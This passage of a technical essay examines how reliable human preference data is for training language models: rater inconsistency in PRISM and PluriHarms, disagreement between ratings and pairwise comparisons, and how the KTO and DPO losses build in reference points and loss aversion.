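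The second case is more serious for preference pairs. If raters consistently prefer whichever of two interchangeable greetings the form describes in warmer terms, more data will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. If they choose at random, the verdicts waste money but do not mislead, because each greeting wins half the time and the inferred lead is correctly zero.

### Repeated answers in PRISM

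To estimate how common unstable ratings are, Ghafouri and colleagues first used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored answers from many models on a 100-point scale. They looked for pairs of similar prompts from the same person and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent.

Only 65 of these 136 pairs contained identical answers, and only 44 also came from the same model. A rating task is supposed to produce different scores for different answers. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs qualify. The larger set probably includes many different answers to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar prompts, but that figure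 may include different answers too.

The 44 exact repetitions are more informative. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another accurate reply about whether one can bury a geocache got scores of 89 and 15. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

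Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these proportions can't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings, because the researchers selected only cases with a large difference in scores. The three scores for the greeting form three pairs, each more than 15 points apart, so one person may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

The classification also depends on the researchers' opinion of the content. If they could think of no reason to have a preference about an exchange, they tended to call the inconsistency a non-attitude. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, in that category. They treat this as support for the taxonomy, but the result follows largely from how they assigned the cases.

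The scores of 10, 50 and 100 are unreliable, but they do not establish that the person had no attitude. She may have found the greeting acceptable each time without knowing which number meant "acceptable". She may also have compared it with other answers she had just seen, which would be a sequence effect or reference dependence. The researchers coded five features of each case, but not the surrounding answers.

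### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

The evidence on wording comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harm of 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts were users' requests, not models' answers. Ghafouri and colleagues used a measure of text similarity to find seven pairs of related prompts. They judged that the prompts in three pairs meant the same thing, and that those in the other four should differ in how harmful they seem.

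Scores for the equivalent pairs differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7%). In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to one request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. Results varied considerably between pairs.

| Topic | Average harm rating of each version | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Difference between the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
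| Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% | Common degrees among executives, or the chief executive's own education |
| Looking for weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% | "Without exploiting them", or "detailed steps" |
| Nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% | Ignoring alarms, or suppressing automatic shutdown |

Each pair differs in more than wording. The two questions about Goldman Sachs have different answers. The two reactor requests describe different actions, and the one with the lower average rating asks how to maximise power output, which may sound more like ordinary engineering.

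The app security pair also conflicts with the researchers' own rules. They decided that a question about self-injury should seem less harmful if the user said she wanted to avoid the risks. In the app question, "without exploiting them" signals good intentions in much the same way, but they treated it as a surface detail.

A framing effect should also push ratings in a consistent direction. In two of the three pairs the averages hardly differed, because people who rated the first version higher were balanced by people who rated it lower. This could happen if different people reacted to different details, but random error could also produce it. If each rating contained random error with a standard deviation of about 17 points, 22% of repeated ratings of the same prompt would differ by more than 30 points. *PluriHarms* never showed a person the same prompt twice, so it has no baseline to rule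 this out. Only the reactor pair shows an average shift, of 14.9 points, and the two versions in that pair differed in content.

The four pairs that were meant to differ give some evidence that the ratings were informative. In all four, people on average rated the version that the researchers expected as more harmful. Only 31 of 392 comparisons reversed the expected order by more than 15 points. In one of these, a clear anomaly, a person rated a description of children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6.

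Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated two pairs of reworded prompts. About 13% of them, or two people, gave equivalent prompts ratings at least 15 points apart. The average shift for the two pairs was 17.7 points, and one of the two shifts was statistically significant. The reported average and spread imply that one pair shifted by at least about 26 points on average, which is practically impossible if only two of the 15 people changed their ratings by 15 points or more. Even without this problem, the survey would be too small to establish how often wording matters.

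The survey materials contain a better comparison, in which the prompt and answer stay the same and only the question changes. One version asks how much the person likes the answer, and the other asks how much she prefers it. A large experiment of this kind, with some people seeing the same question twice, could separate the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency.

### Removing inconsistent raters

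The boldest claim in the paper is that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It depends on a different measure of inconsistency, which needs no repeated or reworded items. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme they then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of her ratings chosen at random}}$$

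A low ratio means a rater gave similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. Raters with a ratio below the median rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than raters above it did. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases harm ratings downwards.

Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful rater should give them different ratings. Suppose a theme contains five prompts with severities of 30, 40, 60, 80 and 90. A strict rater gives 100 to anything above 20 and 0 to everything else. A lenient rater does the same with a cut-off of 50.

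| Rater | Ratings of the five prompts | Average | Variance | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient | 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 60 | 3,000 | About 1.2 |

In the last column, we assume that each rater gives 100 to about half of the prompts she rates, whether inside or outside the theme.

Five random ratings from such a rater have an expected variance of about 2,500. Both raters apply a fixed standard and would give the same ratings tomorrow, yet the lenient one counts as inconsistent. The link between a high ratio and low harm ratings could therefore reflect how strict the raters are.

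*PluriHarms* found that raters' traits, such as their education and experience of toxic content, helped to explain who disagreed about which prompts. Random answers would not produce this pattern, which is another reason to doubt that the variation is mostly noise.

The 18.6% figure is also unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority verdict, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). Together, these 28 changes over 150 prompts make 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine two opposite filters, although it could also refer to a smaller set of prompts. Either way, the filter removed half of the raters, not just a few unreliable ones.

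Some changes are unavoidable when the remaining half is stricter on average, especially for prompts near the cut-off of 50. To show that inconsistency caused the changes, the researchers would have to compare their filter with one that selects equally strict raters regardless of their ratio. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. If the ratio mostly identifies lenient raters, a developer who used it to remove noise would train a stricter model.

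## Do ratings and comparisons measure the same preference?

A rater's verdict can change depending on whether she rates each answer against her own standard or compares two answers and picks the one she likes more, even when the answers and instructions stay the same. People's preferences sometimes reverse between formats like these, and psychologists have several explanations, most of which do not require loss aversion. Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers often disagree, but most of the disagreements involve ties, and much of the rest could be ordinary disagreement between raters.

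### How the format sets the reference point

When a rater compares two answers, each is an obvious standard for the other. A rater who sees only one answer has to judge it against something else, usually what she expected. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes the same contrast in shoppers, who judge two products against each other but judge a single product against something like an expectation.

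Hsee and Leclerc (1998), in *Will Products Look More Attractive When Presented Separately or Together?*, tested the consequences in six studies. Products above people's natural reference point looked better alone than side by side, while those below it looked better side by side. Prospect theory's value function gives the same result. Suppose answer A has quality 6 and answer B has quality 5, with a linear value function and λ = 2.25.

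| What the rater compares each answer with | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| An expectation of 8 | −4.5 | −6.75 |
| An expectation of 3 | +3 | +2 |
| The other answer | +1 | −2.25 |

Seeing the answers together raises both values for the rater who expected an 8 and lowers both for the one who expected a 3. This also happens at λ = 1, so Hsee and Leclerc's result supports reference dependence but is not evidence of loss aversion. A has a higher value than B in every row. The reversals below involve options that differ in at least two ways.

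### Choosing and pricing

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between pairs of hypothetical bets. In one pair, the first bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

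Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Across all pairs, students chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that random errors could not produce this imbalance.

One explanation for why people may choose one bet but put a higher price on the other is the way they work out a price. Someone selling a bet anchors on the amount she could win, which is already in dollars, and reduces it too little to allow for the chance of losing. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, and they give more weight to the chance of winning.

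People also reversed their preferences when real money was at stake. In one version, 14 students played the bets for money, and the experimenters interviewed 11 who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after seeing how someone could exploit the inconsistency to take their winnings, and two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas too (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

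These experiments are weaker evidence about ratings than they seem. In the pair's earlier work, ratings of a bet's attractiveness depended mainly on the probabilities, as choices did, but prices did not. A thumbs-up is closer to an attractiveness rating than to a price. The effect might matter more on a form that asked how many minutes an answer had saved, because the rater could start their estimate from any time mentioned in the answer.

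### Joint and separate evaluation

Another experiment kept the response scale the same and changed only whether people saw the options together. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in a language called KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) report the mean offers in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*.

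| | 70 programs, grade 3.0 | 10 programs, grade 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge in isolation. The students knew what a 4.9 meant at their own university, but few knew whether 10 programs was a lot. When he asked how clear an idea they had of each, on a scale from 1 to 4, the average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience. Seeing both candidates made the difference in experience obvious, so it counted for more.

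He tested this explanation by making a hard-to-judge feature easier to evaluate. Students priced two CD players, one with better sound and one that held more discs. Students who saw both players put a higher price on the better-sounding one, but when each student saw only one player, it got the lower price. When he told other students the usual range of the distortion figure that measured sound quality, the better-sounding player got the higher price whether students saw one player or both.

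The thoroughness of a chatbot answer may be hard to judge alone, because a rater doesn't know what the answer has left out until she sees another that includes it, whereas she can spot an obvious typing error without a comparison. Raters would then prefer a thorough but untidy answer when they compare the two, but give a neat but incomplete one the higher rating when they judge each alone. Hsee found a similar pattern with two dinnerware sets, one with 24 pieces, all intact, and the other with 31 intact pieces and some broken ones. People who saw both sets were willing to pay more for the larger one, but people who saw only one set were willing to pay more if it was the smaller one.

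Hsee and colleagues describe another experiment, which shows how people judge when they know only a reference point. Each student saw a single score from an unfamiliar exam and used it to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10.

| What students knew about the exam | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
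| Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew only the average mostly distinguished scores above it from scores below it. A rater with a rough sense of what a chatbot can usually do might likewise give similar ratings to a poor answer and a very poor one. These figures show no sign of loss aversion. Students who knew the average rated the two weaker scores about 0.5 lower than students who knew nothing did, and the two stronger ones about 0.9 higher. The students had nothing at stake, however, and a rating scale need not be proportional to value.

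### Choosing and rejecting

Asking which of two answers is worse should give the same winner as asking which is better, but in 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that such questions can give different results. In his best-known problem, people decided a custody case between an average parent and one with more good features and more bad ones. Of those asked who should get custody, 64% chose the second parent, and so did 55% of those asked who should be denied it. Shafir proposed that people look for good features when they choose and bad ones when they reject.

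Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. In the custody case, 54.3% of those asked to award custody chose the second parent, and 47.5% of those asked to deny custody chose the same parent. These add up to 101.8%, close to the 100% that consistent preferences would give. Two of the problems showed effects like Shafir's, two showed the opposite and four showed no effect. The average effect was about zero.

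The new data fitted another explanation better. People may feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so differences between the options matter more when they choose. In two problems, the favourite was the same whether people chose or rejected, but its lead was smaller when they rejected. In one, 81.7% chose a particular lottery, but only 68.8% kept it when asked to give one up. In the other, 90.7% voted for a candidate, but only 70.9% kept that candidate when asked whom they would not vote for.

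In the Bradley–Terry model, the lottery's lead would be 1.5 under the first question and 0.8 under the second. A developer who pooled answers to "which is better?" and "which is worse?" would therefore mix two values of κ. Chandrashekar and colleagues' results give little reason to expect many winners to change.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested the two formats on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Thirteen crowdworkers rated 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the same answers in 500 pairs and could call a pair equal. The researchers combined three workers' judgments for each item and checked whether the answer with the higher rating had also won the comparison.

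| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first wins | Comparison: second wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons agreed on only 40.6% of pairs. If their verdicts had been unrelated, with the same totals of wins and ties, they would have agreed on about 33%. But they picked opposite winners in just 14.2% of pairs. In another 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Ties are common on a seven-point scale when most answers are decent, and about 80% of these answers scored above 4. Where both formats picked a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time.

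Bansal and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the format, but different people used each format, and people disagree even when they use the same one. The researchers measured that disagreement separately, giving half a point when only one of two verdicts was a tie. Agreement between one worker's comparisons and the combined verdict of three others was 62.7%. Applying the same rule to the table above gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons. The two figures are not quite equivalent, because the table combines three workers' verdicts on each side, and combined verdicts should be more stable than one person's. Some effect of format may remain, but the headline figure of roughly 60% disagreement greatly overstates it. A better test would include a baseline in which two separate groups use the same format.

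The team also had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge about 42,000 pairs in both formats. Even with the same judge, the formats agreed on only 42% of pairs. Most of the disagreements again involved ties, and 8.9% of pairs were reversals.

The format in which people judged answers also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. When people compared these answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time with no reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers singly instead, the two reward models improved the win rate by similar amounts, 5 and 4.3 percentage points. Each win rate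 could be off by about 4 points by chance, so a larger study is needed to test whether the apparent advantage of training and testing in the same format is real.

### Lawyers' comparisons and rubrics

A developer might still prefer one format if it identified better answers more reliably. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a statute for a client. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality by telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and four other respects. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three answers in pairs or scored each one against a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts wrote for that task.

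| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when the order is exactly as intended and 0 when there is no relation. It makes the gap look larger because it pools many judgments, about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels in a task. If 17 lawyers each independently pick the better answer 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right about 64% of the time.

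Longer answers may account for much of the advantage. The answers meant to be better were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker ones to reverse the difference in length and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share holds for the overall result, the win rate of 66.9% would fall to about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. Length may have helped the rubric scores too, so adjusting only the comparisons doesn't compare the methods fairly. Length can also be part of quality in legal work, where a good answer often covers more exceptions. But two minutes is a short time to compare two legal documents, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers may have saved time by favouring the longer one.

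Bansal and colleagues found no such pattern in their much shorter answers. The answers people preferred and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words, so a preference for length may depend on the task.

The rubric result also provides little evidence about expectations, because a rubric gives raters a written standard, whereas people who press thumbs up or down use their own. The rubrics may have been weak because they were too coarse. Answers of different quality got the same score on about three quarters of the criteria.

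Coarse rating scales hide preferences in model judges too. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a model that judged speech gave the same score to recordings with and without added silence about 85% of the time, but in direct comparisons the recording with added silence won only 6.9% of the time. *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, found that model judges scored answers more accurately when they saw two at once, even though they had a detailed rubric for each answer.

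### One winner or two failures

Even a sensitive comparison doesn't show whether either answer was good enough. The table uses the same two answers, with A at 6 and B at 5, and shows what three raters with different expectations would record if each pressed thumbs up only for answers that exceeded their expectations.

| She expects | Comparison | Thumb for A | Thumb for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A wins | Down | Down |
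| 5.5 | A wins | Up | Down |
| 3 | A wins | Up | Up |

All three raters choose A in the comparison, although the first considers both answers failures and the third is happy with both. The thumbs ratings show this difference, but the first and third raters' thumbs don't show that they prefer A. Each format therefore contains information that the other lacks.

This matters when a developer has preference pairs but wants to use a method such as KTO, which trains on single answers marked desirable or undesirable. The simplest conversion marks every winner desirable and every loser undesirable. These labels match the second rater's thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. But they mark A desirable although the first rater would have rejected it, and B undesirable although the third would have approved it.

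The number of such mismatches depends on how often a rater's expectation lies between the two answers. Suppose the two qualities and the expectation are independent draws from the same distribution. Each is then equally likely to be the middle value, so the expectation lies between the answers in a third of pairs. In the other pairs, both answers fall on the same side of the expectation, so one of the two labels contradicts the thumb the rater would have given. Overall, a third of the labels are wrong. If nearly all of a model's answers exceed expectations, or nearly all fall short, that share approaches a half.

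Splitting pairs also removes any information about how good the answers were overall. Exactly half the labels are "desirable" whether the answers came from an excellent model or a terrible one. A hard question that no model answered well contributes as many desirable answers as an easy one.

The same answer can even get both labels. If a rater ranks four answers, each appears in three pairs. The second-best wins two and loses one, so the conversion marks it desirable twice and undesirable once. Its label depends on which answer it was compared with. Once the developer has separated the pairs, she can't tell which answer that was unless she has kept a record.

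Some comparison forms let raters say that both outputs are bad. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), people who compared synthetic voices in Indian languages could answer "Model A", "Model B", "Both Good" or "Both Bad". This is more informative than a plain tie, but a rater who finds both voices bad and one slightly worse can report only one of those judgments. The study then ranked the systems with a Bradley–Terry model, which does not distinguish two good voices from two bad ones.

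A form could avoid the dilemma by asking which answer is better and how many of the two are good enough. If the rater picks A and says "none", both answers are undesirable, but the developer still knows that A was better. If she says "one", A is desirable and B is not. Without the second question, a developer who adds split pairs to ordinary thumbs data gives "undesirable" two meanings. In the thumbs data, the label means that an answer disappointed someone, but in the pairs it means only that the other answer was better.

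## How do training losses build in a reference point and loss aversion?

Developers can write a reference point, and a separate weight for losses, directly into a preference loss. The best-known example is KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which trains on single answers marked desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues modelled it on prospect theory's value function. But its reference point measures how far the language model has moved during training rather than what a rater expected, and its default settings contain no loss aversion. KTO's successes and failures therefore provide hardly any evidence about how raters feel.

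### KTO step by step

KTO starts with two copies of a model. Training changes one copy, π, and leaves the other, π_ref, as it was. The *implied reward* of an answer y to a prompt x is the logarithm of the ratio of the two copies' probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is DPO's formula for the score without the factor β, which KTO applies later. At the start the copies are identical, so every implied reward is zero. A reward of 12 means that the trained copy is e¹², or about 160,000, times as likely as the other copy to write that exact answer. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so an average increase of 6% per token is enough to produce this ratio in a 200-token answer.

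The next step is the reference point, z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer in relation to everything the model might have written. They therefore define z₀ as the average implied reward of the answers that the trained copy would now write:

$$z_0 = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y')\big]$$

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero while the copies are identical and positive once they differ.

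KTO estimates z₀ from mismatched pairs, because calculating it exactly would require the model to write many new answers, which is slow. Within each small batch of training examples, it pairs every prompt with the answer to the next prompt, so a question about tax might get an answer about cooking. It then averages the implied rewards of these pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. If a batch of three gives rewards of 4, −1 and 3, then z₀ is 2 for all three examples. The correctly matched answers would be a poor sample, because people often chose them for being notably good or bad, and their rewards tend to be extreme.

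Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but add that a person's reference point would be biased too, since people give too much weight to outputs they have recently judged. The two biases are only loosely similar, because a training batch isn't a record of what any rater had just read.

The last step turns the distance from z₀ into a value. Prospect theory's power function makes training numerically unstable, so KTO uses the logistic function σ, which also flattens out in both directions:

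$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The weights λ_D and λ_U apply to desirable and undesirable answers, and β determines how quickly the curve flattens. The loss for each example is its weight minus its value, so training raises the rewards of desirable answers and lowers those of undesirable ones.

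The table shows a desirable answer with β = 0.1, z₀ = 2 and both weights at 1. The last column gives the gradient as a share of its maximum. The gradient determines how strongly the example changes the model.

| Implied reward | Distance from z₀ | Value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −38 | −40 | 0.02 | 7% |
| −8 | −10 | 0.27 | 79% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 12 | 10 | 0.73 | 79% |
| 42 | 40 | 0.98 | 7% |

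At a reward of 12 the value is 0.73. At 42 it is 0.98, and the gradient is about eleven times smaller, so training does little more to raise the probability of an answer that is already much more likely than before. The reference point z₀ matters because it can move. If the model made all the answers it writes more likely and z₀ rose to 12, an answer with a reward of 12 would fall back to a value of 0.50. To make progress, training has to raise the reward of good answers by more than z₀ rises.

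As the first row shows, a desirable answer that has become very unlikely also has a tiny gradient, so it has little effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because such an answer may be mislabeled, but they warn that KTO could also fail to learn from difficult examples that the model needs.

### DPO and other "human-aware" losses

DPO has a reference point too, though its derivation doesn't mention prospect theory. In terms of the implied rewards of a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, its loss is

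$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The loss depends on how far the winner's reward exceeds the loser's, so the loser serves as the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues generalise this idea. They call a loss *human-aware* if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[r(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C$$

Here r is the implied reward, possibly rescaled, and Q is the probability distribution over answers that sets the reference point. The value function v must never decrease, the coefficient a must not be zero, and C may depend only on the data. DPO fits this form if Q puts all its probability on the rejected answer, v is log σ and a is −1.

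This definition requires a reference point but not loss aversion or even a curve, since the straight line v(z) = z qualifies. The name "human-aware" therefore suggests more than the definition requires. In a footnote, Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that they chose the name by analogy with "hardware-aware" methods and do not claim that a simple loss function is fully aware of human behaviour.

They also prove that PPO-Clip, a common choice for the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF, qualifies. For each token, PPO-Clip multiplies the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one by an *advantage*, which is positive if the token led to a better result than usual. It stops rewarding changes to the ratio beyond set limits, so that a single update can't change the model too much. In the proof, the value function is the ratio, with a cap for good tokens and a floor for bad ones.

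The proof requires a reference point of zero, which is constructed by mixing the old and new models. The average log-ratio is zero or above for tokens from the new model and zero or below for tokens from the old one, so it is exactly zero for some mixture of the two. PPO training doesn't compute this mixture. The advantage is closer to a reference point in the psychological sense, because it compares a result with an expected one, but the proof treats it as fixed data. The theorem is correct, but it describes PPO's algebra and doesn't show that PPO contains a model of human judgment.

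Loss aversion is separate from membership of the class. One can measure it by dividing the fall in value from a loss by the rise from an equal gain. For DPO's log σ, moving 2 below the reference point lowers the value by 1.43, while moving 2 above raises it by 0.57, a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio is 1.6 at a distance of 1 and 4.9 at a distance of 4, with distances measured after multiplication by β. This asymmetry is a by-product of taking the logarithm of a Bradley–Terry probability, not the result of fitting a curve to people's choices. KTO's σ is symmetrical, so with equal weights the ratio is always 1. By this measure, KTO is less loss-averse by default than DPO.

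The choice of reference point can affect how strongly training pushes to make a preferred answer more likely. Afanasyev and Iov (2026) object in *SLIME* that a loss based on the gap between two answers can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose the preferred answer's implied reward drops from 0 to −5 and the other answer's drops from 0 to −20. With β = 0.1, DPO's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20, and its push to make the preferred answer more likely shrinks to 36% of its initial strength. KTO's push for the same answer would still have 94% of its initial strength if z₀ stayed at zero, because it depends on that answer's own reward rather than on the gap. Afanasyev and Iov did not test KTO, so this is a prediction from the formulas.

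### The 2024 experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues first tested whether human-aware losses work better than others. They trained seven models from the Pythia and Llama families, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on three public preference datasets. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with answers from the datasets. The two human-aware losses, DPO and a simplified PPO, matched or beat the two other methods at every size, but the difference was significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. The test covered only two losses of each kind, and the methods differ in many other ways, so the advantage can't be attributed to the reference point.

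The simplified PPO used no reward model, only a reward of +1 for every winner and −1 for every loser. Surprisingly, it performed about as well as DPO on all but the largest model. This result suggested that a plain good-or-bad signal might be enough, and led to KTO.

To train models with KTO, the team split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable answer. When the models were first trained to imitate good answers, KTO was competitive with DPO at all sizes. Without that first stage, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly on two of them, and there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. The answers from models trained with DPO had become much longer and sometimes included invented turns of conversation.

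In the only test with human judges, workers compared a model's answer with the dataset's answer to each of 214 prompts. They preferred the KTO model's answer 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%. These results don't show which part of KTO was responsible for its higher rates.

The team studied that by changing one part at a time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, and tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). They kept the undesirable weight λ_U at 1 throughout.

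| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO (λ_D = 1) | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| log σ instead of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line instead of σ | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| λ_D = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| λ_D = 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| λ_D = 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| λ_D = 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| DPO, for comparison | 40.0 | 44.1 |

Removing the reference point cost 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. Random variation could account for much of this. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) later reported that KTO's GSM8K score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across runs that differed only in random seed. If the 2024 runs varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The shape of the curve made a larger difference. Even without its reference point, KTO beat both versions that kept the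 reference point but replaced σ.

Halving λ_D doubles the relative weight on bad answers, which brings it close to Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25. The BBH score then fell from 52.6 to 30.5. Doubling λ_D also lowered scores, and equal weights gave the best result on both tests. The choice of λ_D mattered less on a programming test, where scores ranged only from 30.3 to 32.8 across all five values and standard KTO was near the bottom of that range. KTO also scored lower than DPO on a multilingual question-answering test, at 31.2 against 36.5.

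These results aren't evidence against loss aversion in raters either, because no human supplied the training labels and the tests measured correct answers rather than satisfaction.

### The weights in practice

Equal weights are only the default. For n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

When there are equal numbers of good and bad answers, the bad ones therefore get 0.67 to 1 times the weight of the good ones. Read as a λ, this ratio is lower than most estimates for people, which are above 1. The researchers suggest that producing good outputs matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks, but that the reverse may hold for tasks such as preventing toxic language.

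The weights also compensate for scarce data. When the team discarded 90% of the desirable examples, they raised λ_D to 13.33 and left λ_U at 1, and the model still outperformed one trained with DPO. The higher λ_D corrects for the missing examples, so it isn't an estimate of how much people value gains relative to losses.

Other developers use the weights in the same way. *LaneRoPE* (2026) sets λ_D to 1 and λ_U to 0.7 and describes them as weights for unbalanced datasets. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) adapt the approach to control tasks such as robotics, replacing good and bad answers with safe and unsafe stretches of behaviour. They say that their two weights reflect loss aversion, but they calculate them from the numbers of safe and unsafe examples and a setting they choose. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites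 KTO's "asymmetric weighting" as support for the idea that negative feedback carries more information than positive feedback. However, KTO's standard weights are equal, and its recommended range favours positive feedback.

Some uses of KTO involve no raters. In *Step-KTO* (2025), an answer to a mathematics problem is labelled desirable if a program finds that it matches the known solution. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends KTO to feedback from running code. Programs don't have expectations or feel disappointment, so the reference point in these cases doesn't model a rater.

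### Where KTO departs from prospect theory

Even with human labels, z₀ doesn't represent a rater's expectation. The two raters in the first section gave the same answer opposite labels because one expected a 5 and the other a 9. KTO uses the same z₀ for both, because z₀ depends only on the two copies of the model and the batch. With equal weights, the two labels push the model equally in opposite directions and cancel out.

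More generally, suppose that a share p of raters mark an answer desirable and the rest mark it undesirable. Their combined loss is

$$p\lambda_D + \big[(1-p)\lambda_U - p\lambda_D\big]\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big)$$

Training makes the answer more likely only if the bracket is negative, which requires

$$p > \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D + \lambda_U}$$

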